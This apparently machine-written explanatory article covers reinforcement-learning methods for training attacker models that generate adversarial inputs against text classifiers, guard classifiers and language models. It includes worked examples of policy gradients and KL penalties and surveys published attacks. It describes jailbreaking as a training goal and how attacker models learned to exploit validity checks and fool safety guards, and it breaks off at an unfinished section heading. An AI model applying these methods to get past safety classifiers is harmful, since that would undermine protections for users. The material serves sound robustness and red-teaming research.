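# Using reinforcement learning to generate adversarial inputs against text classifiers and language models

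## Classifiers, language models and how reinforcement learning searches for inputs

A text classifier sorts text into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or positive and negative film reviews. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, continues a text one piece at a time. Both fail on some inputs, and researchers look for those inputs to measure how reliable a system is or to fix faults before users encounter them. For language models, this search is usually called red teaming. People used to do most of it by hand, but since 2019 some researchers have used reinforcement learning to train a second model to do it. The second model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

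The model under attack is the *target model*, and the model that writes the inputs is the *attacker model*. It is called the attacker model even when the target's own developer runs it, which is common.

Both kinds of target, classifiers and language models, process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of ten thousand entries or more. A classifier takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each class, such as 0.93 for "favorable" and 0.07 for "hostile". The class with the highest probability becomes the label. A language model takes the same kind of sequence and returns the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. It first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then applies a function called softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities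 add up to one. Software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. The attacker model is usually a language model too, and training it means changing these probabilities.

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen because the target fails on it. A classifier fails when it gives the wrong label to an input that a human reader would have labeled correctly. A language model has no single correct output, so someone first has to decide which outputs count as failures.

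### Why gradients are awkward for text

The standard attack on image classifiers uses gradients. A gradient gives, for every number in the input, the direction in which a tiny change would make a wrong answer more likely. Pixels are numbers, so the attacker can make that change, recompute the gradient and repeat. Text is made of discrete tokens, which cannot be changed by small amounts. The target converts each token into a vector, and a gradient exists for those vectors, but a small step away from one token's vector generally lands on a point that corresponds to no token. Researchers can still use the gradient as a hint about which token to swap in. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that such searches can end in nonsensical strings of characters, which are poor evidence about the failures that users will meet.

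The other obstacle is that computing the target's gradient requires its weights, which companies that serve models over the internet normally keep private. An outsider can send inputs and see outputs or scores, which is called black-box access.

Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs a gradient only through the attacker model, whose weights the researcher holds. The target's behavior enters the calculation as a number, the reward, and how that number is computed doesn't matter. Perez and colleagues therefore assume nothing about the inner workings of the target or of the program that scores it. One of their example scorers is a short, non-differentiable Python function that checks whether the output contains a social security number.

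Reinforcement learning takes a great many queries because a reward is a single number for an entire text, whereas a gradient carries information about every token. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), attacker models wrote 100,000 test inputs in one task and 40,000 in another.

### The training loop

The methods differ in many details, but nearly all of them run the same cycle:

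1. The attacker model writes an input $x$.
2. The target model reads $x$ and returns an output $y$, which is a label with its probabilities or a piece of text.
3. A judge turns $y$ into a reward $R$. The judge may be a classifier, another language model or an ordinary program.
4. An update to the attacker model's weights makes high-reward texts more probable and low-reward texts less so, and the cycle starts again.

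In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the attacker model is the *policy*, written $\pi$. Hong and colleagues give the objective that such training tries to maximize, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward over the texts that the attacker model writes and the outputs that the target returns. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the attacker model before training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

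An attack's purpose is defined almost entirely by $R$. Against a classifier, the aim is to make it assign a text to any wrong class or to a particular class the attacker has chosen. Against a language model, one aim is to make it write toxic text in response to an input that asks for nothing harmful. The other is jailbreaking, where the attacker tries to make the target answer a harmful request it has been trained to refuse. A researcher can switch between these aims by changing the judge and the starting material and keeping the rest of the loop the same.

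### The policy gradient, worked on three prompts

Step 4 needs a rule for changing the weights. The usual rule is the policy gradient. In words: sample some texts, compare the reward of each with the average, raise the probability of the texts that did better than average and lower the probability of the others, in proportion to the difference. As a formula,

$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\,\big]$$

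where $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ stands for the attacker model's weights, and $b$ is a baseline, in the simplest case the average reward. The difference $R - b$ is known as the advantage.

A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the attacker model can write only three prompts, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first never works and earns a reward of 0, the second earns 0.2 and the third 0.9. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this same stripped-down setting, and there the gradient for each prompt's logit comes out as its probability times its advantage:

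- Prompt 1: 0.5 × (0 − 0.24) = −0.12
- Prompt 2: 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.24) = −0.012
- Prompt 3: 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.24) = +0.132

So training pushes the third logit up and the other two down. The table shows what happens when the trainer repeats the update, multiplying each gradient by 5. This step size is deliberately large so that the drift shows quickly.

| Updates so far | Prompt 1 (reward 0) | Prompt 2 (reward 0.2) | Prompt 3 (reward 0.9) | Expected reward |
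|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.291 | 0.299 | 0.410 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.899 | 0.821 |

Prompt 2 (the middle column) sometimes makes the target fail, and it keeps its share through the first update because its reward is only just below the average. The average then rises to 0.429, well above prompt 2's reward of 0.2, and the gradient for that prompt goes from −0.012 to −0.068. Two updates later its share has fallen almost to zero, so someone using this method to list the target's weaknesses would miss this one.

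A real attacker model can't be trained from a table like this, because a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens allows $10^{40}$ possible texts of ten tokens. The trainer instead estimates the gradients from samples. If the attacker model writes prompt 3, that sample gives gradient estimates of −0.33, −0.198 and +0.528 for the three logits. Samples of the other prompts give different estimates, and on average the estimates equal the exact gradients above. The estimate from any one batch can be far off, which is a large part of why this kind of training is unstable.

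Researchers usually start with a language model that already writes fluent text, because a model with random weights writes gibberish, which mostly gets zero reward. If every sample gets zero, the average is also zero, so every advantage is zero and the update changes nothing. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes writing a text as a sequence of actions, one per token, with a reward only at the end. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the whole text as a single action with a single reward. The toy example does the same, and this view is easier to follow for most of the cases below.

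Two refinements are common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Hong and colleagues used, limits how far one round of updates can change the policy. It removes the incentive to raise a text's probability further once that probability has grown by a set fraction. With a limit of 20 per cent, the first round in the table would have stopped raising prompt 3's probability at 0.24 instead of taking it to 0.41. PPO also trains an extra model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't need the extra model because it samples several texts from the same starting point and uses their average reward as the baseline.

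### What the KL penalty does

Nothing in the table stops the third prompt from reaching a probability of one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or spreads it over several texts only if they tie. This would be true even with better exploration or a flawless judge.

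Mode collapse occurs when the attacker model repeats one successful text or a small family of near-copies. It is a serious defect in red teaming, which aims to find the many ways in which a target fails. It matters less to a researcher looking for a *universal attack*, one text that causes the failure whatever other input it is combined with, because one good text is enough.

With the penalty in place the best policy is a compromise. Korbak and colleagues derive its form:

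$$\pi^*(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and $R(x)$ is the reward that the text $x$ earns. The formula multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For the three prompts with $\beta$ = 0.5, it gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.21 and 0.56, so the third prompt is the most likely, but the second would still be sampled about a fifth of the time.

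The penalty on a single text is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, so it becomes a bonus for texts that are now less likely. Training would settle at probabilities of 0.23, 0.21 and 0.56 because reward minus penalty is then 0.38 for all three prompts, and shifting probability between them gains nothing. The policy in the last row of the table has an expected reward of 0.82, but subtracting the expected penalty leaves about 0.25, hardly more than the untrained model's 0.24.

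The protection depends on $\beta$, though. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the same formula gives prompt 3 a probability above 0.99, so the penalty has almost no effect. At $\beta$ = 1, prompt 3's probability falls to 0.36, slightly below that of prompt 1, which never works. Raising $\beta$ preserves variety but lowers the reward.

The penalty also helps keep the attack texts readable, which is probably its more important use for many attackers. If the judge scores only the target's output, the reward doesn't depend on how the *input* reads, so an attacker model that found a string of junk that triggered the failure would be rewarded for repeating it. A reference model trained on ordinary text gives junk a tiny probability, so drifting toward junk incurs a large penalty. Lambert notes that many people who now train language models to reason have switched the KL term off. They have a test for correct answers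 and care less about the wording. Someone who wants readable attack texts has to keep the term or find a substitute, such as a term in the reward that scores the input.

### A reusable generator or a fresh search each time

The loop produces a trained attacker model, and writing another attack with it takes no more compute than running any language model of that size. Older adversarial research usually took an existing input, such as a film review, searched for a small change that flipped its label, and then started over with the next review. Hong and colleagues describe this as the difference between perturbing inputs and generating new ones, and add that the two approaches can share techniques. The approaches differ more sharply in how many queries they need. If each new search takes 200 queries to the target, a generator that took 40,000 queries to train uses fewer in total after 200 inputs,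 assuming its attacks work about as often.

That assumption can fail in both directions. A search works on a single input and can succeed where a generator fails. A generator may have learned regularities across inputs that no single search would reveal, but it learned them against one version of one target. Once the developer repairs that target, someone has to test the generator again and very likely retrain it. In an intermediate case, researchers run the whole training loop, keep the best text it produced and discard the attacker model.

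### Counting successes and measuring variety

Most papers report attack success rate first. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful, where the judge is a function that returns 1 or 0 for each output. The rate is mostly safe for comparing two settings within one experiment. They argue that rates from different studies often can't be compared at all, because studies use the same name for different quantities.

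The biggest source of confusion in reported success rates is what counts as one attempt. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent success rate if the rules allow 50 independent tries at each goal and count the goal as reached when any try succeeds. The denominator also varies, and may be all the texts an attacker model wrote or a fixed list of test scenarios. So does the threshold for success. Hong and colleagues, for instance, count a reply as toxic when a classifier's toxicity probability reaches a cutoff, and they report results over a range of cutoffs.

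A judge that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies will produce a success rate of 2 per cent against a target that never fails. Perez and colleagues worry even more about missed harm, because researchers never see a type of harm that the judge overlooks. Reinforcement learning makes false alarms worse. The attacker model trains on the judge's verdicts, so it is rewarded for any input that reliably triggers a false alarm, just as it would be for a real success. A success rate is therefore less trustworthy when it comes from the judge that supplied the reward than when it comes from a judge the attacker model never trained against.

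A high success rate is compatible with complete mode collapse, so papers on red teaming usually report a measure of variety next to it. The most common is Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Texygen*, a platform for testing text generators. BLEU is an older score for how many short runs of words one text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats each text in a collection as the candidate and all the others as references, then averages:

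$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) \;=\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \text{BLEU}\big(x,\; S \setminus \{x\}\big)$$

A higher Self-BLEU score means more repetition. The score depends heavily on the length of the word runs. One generator that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 0.950 on runs of two words and 0.489 on runs of five, so a score means little without the run length. Comparing every text with every other is slow for large collections, so researchers take samples. Perez and colleagues compare each test question with 1,000 others and keep the highest overlap. Hong and colleagues average over random subsets of 100 texts and subtract the result from one, so in their charts higher means *more* variety.

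Self-BLEU sees only wording. "How old are you?" and "What is your age?" have no word in common and count as entirely different. Embedding distance is meant to catch such pairs. A separate model, $\phi$, converts each text into a vector, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to one for near-paraphrases, and the distance is

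$$d(x, x') \;=\; 1 - \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

averaged over pairs of texts. It inherits the blind spots of the embedding model, and a collection can look varied on one measure and repetitive on the other, which is the reason for reporting both.

Hong and colleagues compute both measures only over the texts that succeeded. This restriction is sensible, since an attacker model that writes a thousand different harmless questions has found no failures in the target. Still, variety does not guarantee coverage, because a few successful prompts that differ from one another will score well on both measures even if the attacker has missed most of the target's failures.

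## Rewriting a text so that a classifier mislabels it

The earliest attacks in this line of research take a text that the target already labels correctly, such as a hostile film review, and rewrite it until the label changes. This exposes a mistake only if the correct label stays the same. If the rewrite turns the hostile review into a friendly one, the new label is correct. The attacker model therefore has to change the classifier's label without changing the one a human reader would give, even though no human reads its rewrites during training.

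### An attacker model that paraphrases and misspells

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, attacked two convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors along the text. One read IMDB film reviews word by word and classified them as positive or negative. The other read AG's News items character by character and sorted them into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The researchers had black-box access to each classifier and some labeled texts that it had not trained on.

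Their attacker model has an encoder that turns the original text into vectors and a decoder that generates a new text from them. The encoder mixes each word's vector with information about its characters so that it can handle misspellings. An attention layer then weights the words and combines them into one summary vector. The researchers train this layer to predict the target's output, so it learns which words the target relies on. At each position, the decoder uses the summary to compute another vector, which indicates whether the word there needs changing. The decoder then selects a word, and a second decoder spells it letter by letter, correctly or not.

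Before any reinforcement learning, the model trained on 5 million pairs of paraphrases, with random typing errors added to at most a tenth of the words. This taught it to paraphrase and misspell, but not which changes fool the target. For that, Vijayaraghavan and Roy used the reward

$$r = R_A + 0.5\,R_S + 0.25\,R_L$$

$R_A$ is one minus the probability that the target assigns to the correct label. $R_S$ comes from a separate network that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. $R_L$ comes from another network, trained to approximate edit distance (the number of characters to insert, delete or replace), and is high when the rewrite looks like the original. For each update, the attacker model generates one version by random sampling and another by always choosing the most probable token. The second version's reward is the baseline, so training favors sampled rewrites that earn a higher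 reward than the second version.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the attacker model can make up for a low value on one term with a high value on another. If both similarity scores run from 0 to 1, an unchanged review that the target labels correctly with full confidence gets a reward of 0.75, while a completely unrelated text that gets the opposite label receives 1. Pretraining makes such a text unlikely, but the reward doesn't rule it out. When the researchers set the two similarity weights close to zero, the output began to drift from the original.

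They report relative drops in the target's accuracy of 79.4 per cent on film reviews and 72.2 per cent on news. The table converts these to the remaining accuracy.

| Attack | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| Change to a random word | 87.7% | 80.5% |
| Translation into German and back | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Attacker model, pretraining only | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 28.1% | 30.5% |
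| Attacker model after reinforcement learning | 18.5% | 24.8% |

Reinforcement learning caused most of the fall in accuracy, since the pretrained model alone left the film classifier at 55.7 per cent. The details of the architecture mattered less. Removing the vector that signals where to make changes shrank the relative falls by 8 and 6 percentage points. But DeepWordBug, an older method that finds the important words and misspells them, came within 10 points of the full system without any training.

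### Searching for synonyms instead

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, went further without training an attacker model at all. Their method, TextFooler, starts from scratch with every text:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the target's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall.
2. Take the top word and collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Keep those with the same part of speech that leave the sentence close to the original in embedding distance.
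3. If any of them changes the label, use the one that preserves the meaning best and stop. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

On IMDB reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of the same type of word-based convolutional network from 89.2 per cent to zero by changing 3.5 per cent of the words. It cut the accuracy of BERT, a stronger classifier built on a pretrained language model, from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent. The attack depends on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent with ranking.

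TextFooler's drawback is that it needed many queries, averaging 524 per IMDB review against the convolutional network and 1,134 against BERT. Judging by these numbers, the reasons to train an attacker model in 2019 were speed and reuse, because TextFooler's search was better at causing errors.

### Learning edits that work across a collection

In *ReinforceBug*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021) tried a different way to make attacks reusable. Their attacker model learns a policy for editing a whole collection of texts at once instead of writing sentences, on the theory that a classifier's weak spots are particular words that recur across many inputs.

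The policy receives a list of words that matter to the target, found by deleting words as in TextFooler. In each action, the policy picks a word, a type of edit and a replacement, and the program applies the edit in every text that contains the word and hasn't yet fooled the target. There are 14 types of edit. Some damage the spelling, such as by dropping a letter or swapping in one that looks similar. Others insert a synonym, add a related word, or switch between forms such as "August" and "Aug". After an edit, the policy can't pick that word again for the rest of the episode.

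Sabir and colleagues also protect functional parts of the text. The policy may never change web addresses, because a phishing email with a broken link no longer works. It also may not change names in emails or Yelp reviews. A rewrite gets no reward if its meaning differs too much from the original or if it contains too many spelling or grammar errors. Otherwise, the reward for a rewrite that fools the target increases with the drop in the target's confidence and with closeness in meaning, and decreases with errors and the share of words changed. If a rewrite only lowers the target's confidence, the reward equals the size of the drop. PPO trains the policy on the average reward over the affected texts.

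They tested it on four targets, with these success rates on texts held out from the policy's training:

| Target | ReinforceBug | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 31.8% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Twitter spam | 12.7% | 12.6% | 64.7% |
| Toxic comments | 30.2% | 16.1% | 34.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 46.2% | 39.3% | 50.4% |

ReinforceBug's average lead over TextFooler is 8 points, but it has almost no lead on tweets. TextBugger, a search that mixes misspellings with word swaps, has the highest success rate throughout, but it changed between a fifth and two fifths of the words. On the tweets used for training, TextFooler and TextBugger also altered nearly all the web addresses, which ReinforceBug never did. Because the methods worked under different constraints, their success rates alone aren't enough to rank them.

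The policy's success rates on new texts were close to those on its training texts (31.8 against 33.2 per cent for email), and it took about half to two thirds of TextFooler's time, not counting training. Its rewrites also fooled classifiers with other architectures 46 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 16 per cent for one email classifier to 72 per cent for one toxicity classifier. Some of the toxicity figures may be inflated, because one of those classifiers had a balanced accuracy of only 69 per cent and would have mislabeled many of the comments anyway.

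### No reward for an invalid rewrite

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, went back to a model that writes whole sentences. They started from T5, a pretrained language model that someone had already fine-tuned to paraphrase, and trained it with the policy gradient and a KL penalty. The reward for turning $x$ into $x'$ is

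$$r(x,x') = \max\big(0,\; \min(10,\; 35\,\delta(x,x')\,V(x,x'))\big)$$

$V$ is the fall in the target's confidence in the correct label. $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite passes every validity check and 0 otherwise. Because $\delta$ multiplies the rest of the reward, the attacker model can't make up for lost meaning by lowering the target's confidence further, as it could with Vijayaraghavan and Roy's sum. A fall of 0.29 already reaches the cap of 10 points, so lowering the target's confidence from 0.95 to 0.66 gets the same reward as changing its label.

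Three of the checks are small language models that reject rewrites that probably contradict the original, differ too much from it in meaning, or are not acceptable English. Roth and colleagues added two more checks after seeing the attacker model exploit the first three. It had learned to write very short sentences and to soften a review by adding "however" or "nonetheless". The added checks require a rewrite to be similar in length to the original and forbid such connecting words unless the original has them in the same place.

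An attack counts as successful if at least one of 48 rewrites passes the checks and fools the target. In the best run, the attack succeeded on 85.5 per cent of short film reviews and 88.1 per cent of sentences from financial news. The untrained paraphraser, generating text the same way, succeeded on 14.5 and 11.3 per cent. TextFooler, held to the same checks, reached 67.7 and 50.9 per cent. Jin and colleagues had tested TextFooler on reviews from the same film collection, where it fooled BERT on about 87 per cent of those BERT first labelled correctly. The targets differ, but the looser rules in that earlier test probably explain some of the gap.

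A heavier search did slightly better than the trained model, at 93.9 and 91.2 per cent, but it took about 1,000 queries per text, compared with 48 for the trained model. This comparison leaves out the queries used in training. Each training pass over the film data scored about 49 rewrites of each of 2,972 reviews, or some 146,000 texts, and the settings allowed up to 100 passes. The heavier search could attack about 150 reviews with the queries from a single pass. Training is therefore worthwhile only for someone who wants to attack many texts or wants many rewrites of each one. On average, 20 of the 48 rewrites of each film review succeeded.

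### How often the right answer survived

All of these success rates assume that the correct label hasn't changed. Some of the researchers asked people.

| Attack | What people checked | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayaraghavan and Roy | 100 successful film-review rewrites | 94.6% |
| TextFooler | 100 short film reviews | 92% |
| TextFooler | 100 sentence pairs | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues' trained model | Rewrites of 41 financial sentences | 59% |
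| The heavy search, in the same test | Rewrites of the same 41 sentences | 50% |

Sabir and colleagues report no human evaluation, so ReinforceBug's success rates rest on automatic checks alone.

The sentence pairs come from a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" doesn't, because the kid might be a boy. Replacing "kid" with "girl" therefore changes the correct label here, though it wouldn't in a film review. Roth and colleagues give an even clearer example from a test where the target classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. One of the searches changed "How" to "When" in "How can I get some free technical information", and the target's label changed from "description" to "number", a category that includes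 dates. This counted as a successful attack even though the new label was correct.

The gap between 94.6 and 59 per cent is hard to interpret. For Roth and colleagues, three co-authors labeled the texts without knowing which method had written each one, judging whether a sentence would move a share price up, down or not at all. Changing one verb can reverse the meaning of a financial sentence of at most 32 tokens, but a few changed words rarely reverse the verdict of an IMDB review, which averages over 200 words, so the reviews were probably an easier test. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's annotators also rated the similarity of rewrite and original at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, which suggests that the rewrites preserved the verdict better than the content.

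In Roth and colleagues' test, the untrained paraphraser kept the label every time, though on fewer and presumably easier sentences. After reinforcement learning, it kept the label 59 per cent of the time. Training selects for texts that lower the classifier's confidence and pass the checks. A rewrite that changes the meaning without the checks catching it meets both conditions, and is often easier to find than one the classifier really gets wrong. During training, the model dropped the words that made a review negative, cut sentences off halfway, inserted phone numbers and reused the same few phrases for many different inputs. Because two in five of the rewrites that people checked hadn't kept the label, the 88 per cent success rate greatly overstates how often the classifier was shown to be wrong.

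### Training a safety classifier on the texts that fool it

A developer can add successful rewrites to the classifier's training data with the original label, which is the simplest form of adversarial training. Jin and colleagues tried this once with BERT, and its accuracy on short film reviews under a fresh attack rose modestly, from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent.

Since 2025 several groups have repeated the step in rounds against a *guard classifier*, which reads what users send to a chatbot, and sometimes the replies, and flags harmful content. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, built one called DuoGuard. They started from about 2 million labeled texts, 81 per cent of them English. An attacker model with 8 billion parameters rewrote each text eight times in English, French, German or Spanish, and a guard with 0.5 billion parameters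 labeled the rewrites. The researchers then added the rewrites that the guard mislabeled to the training data and retrained it from scratch.

The attacker model learns by direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Here the preferred text is one that the guard mislabeled. Deng and colleagues call this offline reinforcement learning, because DPO has the same optimum as a reward with a KL penalty. With the guard's loss as the reward, the formula that Korbak and colleagues derived becomes

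$$\pi^*(x') \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')\; p(y \mid x')^{-1/\beta}$$

where $p(y \mid x')$ is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label $y$. At $\beta$ = 1, a rewrite that gets 0.1 gains nine times as much weight as one that gets 0.9. Deng and colleagues prove that for a suitable $\beta$ the two players converge to an equilibrium where neither can improve alone. The proof lets each player choose any probability distribution it likes, which a real network trained for a couple of rounds can't do.

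A guard's F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that it flags. DuoGuard averaged 74.9 over six English benchmarks, while LlamaGuard3, a larger guard from Meta with 8 billion parameters, averaged 63.4. In German, DuoGuard scored 71.9 and LlamaGuard3 scored 61.3. However, LlamaGuard3 was ahead by 6 to 8 points on two of the six English benchmarks.

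It is also unclear how much the trained attacker model contributed. The biggest gains came in the first round, for Spanish and German. In the published algorithm, the attacker model generates that round's rewrites before its first update. Of those rewrites, 87 per cent were in languages other than English, so the extra training text in those languages may account for much of the improvement.

Changed meaning is again a problem, and its consequences are worse here. Deng and colleagues give the attacker model different instructions for safe and unsafe originals so that the label carries over, and they mention filtering and self-judgment as further safeguards. But if a rewrite of a harmful request comes out harmless, the guard correctly labels it safe. Unless a filter catches the rewrite, the procedure counts that label as an error, trains the attacker model to produce similar rewrites, and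 then trains the guard to label the harmless text harmful.

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, ran into this problem at Apple. They trained a 7-billion-parameter attacker model with GRPO, using the loss of their 300-million-parameter guard as the reward and a very weak KL penalty ($\beta$ = 0.01). When they read the attacker's output, they found unsafe texts where they had asked for safe ones, and safe texts where they had asked for unsafe ones. The table gives the guard's scores on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user messages, as they added generated texts to its training data. The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes performance over all cutoffs.

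| Guard's training | F1 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus texts from an attacker model fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus a second round | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Most of the first fall in F1 came before reinforcement learning. The area under the curve rose at that point, so the guard may have needed a new cutoff more than new data. The second round of reinforcement learning made both numbers clearly worse. Ilin and colleagues had recognised the danger of very high-loss texts in another part of their pipeline, where they pick hard examples for ordinary fine-tuning and discard the 20 per cent with the highest loss as likely anomalies. A reward equal to the loss gives the attacker model the highest reward for texts of that kind.

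*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DuoGuard's design to Chinese and adds some protection against wrong labels. Its attacker model rewrites each text four times and gives every rewrite a quality score from 1 to 5. DPO then favors rewrites that fool the guard and score at least 3. For the original training data, four language models vote on each label and a fifth breaks ties. The vote checks those labels directly, but the quality score protects the rewrites' labels only partly, because a well-written rewrite of a harmful text may no longer be harmful.

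Yu and colleagues' largest guard, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 89.8, about 16 per cent above the next best model, Qwen3Guard. They built the test set with the same pipeline as the training data, using categories of harm drawn from Chinese regulations, so only their guard had been trained on the test's definition of harm.

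## One sentence that gets the same label with every input

A universal attack uses the same text for every input, whereas the attacks described so far need a new one each time. Universal attacks are easiest to look for in classifiers that read two texts at once, because the attacker can fix one text while the other varies. In textual entailment, the task in TextFooler's test on sentence pairs, the classifier receives a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is that two men are racing on bicycles, "two men are riding bikes" follows from it, while "the men are brothers" is neutral.

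Guo and colleagues looked for a readable hypothesis that a classifier would label "entailment" whatever the premise. Their attacker model writes without seeing any premise, so it has to learn to write hypotheses that work with all of them. Earlier researchers had used gradients to find universal triggers, but hadn't aimed for readable sentences. Guo and colleagues also had no collection of successful attacks for the model to imitate, so reinforcement learning was the obvious choice.

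### Reading logits as predictions of reward

The state $s_t$ is the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the only reward, $R$, comes at the end of the text. With the policy gradient, the attacker model learns only from texts it has written, so it must already write fluently when this training starts. On a standard text-generation task, Guo and colleagues trained one model from random weights with the policy gradient alone. It scored 0.00 on BLEU, compared with 41.70 for their own method.

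Q-learning is the main alternative. The model estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected reward for adding token $a$ to text $s$ and then continuing. It can learn these estimates from any text, including text that people wrote. However, because the only reward comes at the end, the model has to base most estimates on its estimate for the next position, so errors spread. Each update also corrects the value of just one token in the vocabulary.

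Soft Q-learning, which Guo and colleagues took from robotics, adds a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens random. If the bonus has a weight of one, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;=\; \frac{\exp Q^*(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q^*(s,a')}$$

This is the same softmax that a language model already applies to its logits. The researchers therefore need no extra network and can simply treat each logit as a Q-value. The logarithm of the denominator is the value of the state:

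$$V(s) \;=\; \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

Taking logarithms in the first formula gives $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The Q-value of a token is also the reward at that step plus the value of the state it leads to, leaving out a discount for later rewards. Combining the two gives the *path consistency* condition:

$$V(s_t) \;=\; r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For the best policy, this equation holds for every token in every state, including bad tokens. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. The values $V$ come from a slowly updated copy of the model, which keeps the target stable.

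This single-step version still relies on an estimate for the next state. Adding up the equations from position $t$ to the last position $T$ cancels all the values in between and leaves the multi-step version:

$$V(s_t) \;=\; R - \sum_{l=t}^{T} \log \pi(a_l \mid s_l)$$

Now the final reward trains every position directly. Guo and colleagues use both versions together.

Suppose only two texts are possible, each one token long, with rewards of 2 and 0. The Q-values are the rewards, so $V = \log(e^2 + e^0) = 2.127$, and the better text gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$. The equation holds for both texts, since 2 − log 0.881 = 2.127 and 0 − log 0.119 = 2.127, and no other split of the probabilities satisfies both. A model that starts at 0.5 for each text has $V$ = 0.693, but the better text gives 2 − log 0.5 = 2.693, so the update raises that text's probability to close the gap.

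Extending the example to two-token texts shows how an early token gets credit. Each token is A or B, and only the text AA gets a reward, which is 2. After an A, the choice is the same as before, so the value is 2.127. After a B, neither continuation gets a reward, so the value is log 2 = 0.693, all of it from the randomness bonus. These two values are the Q-values of the first token, and the softmax gives A a probability of 0.81, even though the reward comes only after the second token.

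The randomness bonus amounts to a KL penalty whose reference model gives all tokens equal probability. It preserves variety but does nothing to keep the text readable, so Guo and colleagues had to include readability in the reward.

Because the consistency equation applies to any text, the attacker model can train on existing sentences and its own samples at the same time. Maximum likelihood training, the usual way to train a language model, raises the probability of every sentence in the data. Soft Q-learning moves each sentence's probability toward the level set by its reward. Every update also adjusts the logits of the whole vocabulary, since $\log \pi$ contains the softmax denominator.

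Guo and colleagues found the method hard to apply to a model already trained with maximum likelihood, probably because the logits of such a model don't represent expected reward. This drawback matters because most later attacker models start from that kind of model.

### The attack on an entailment classifier

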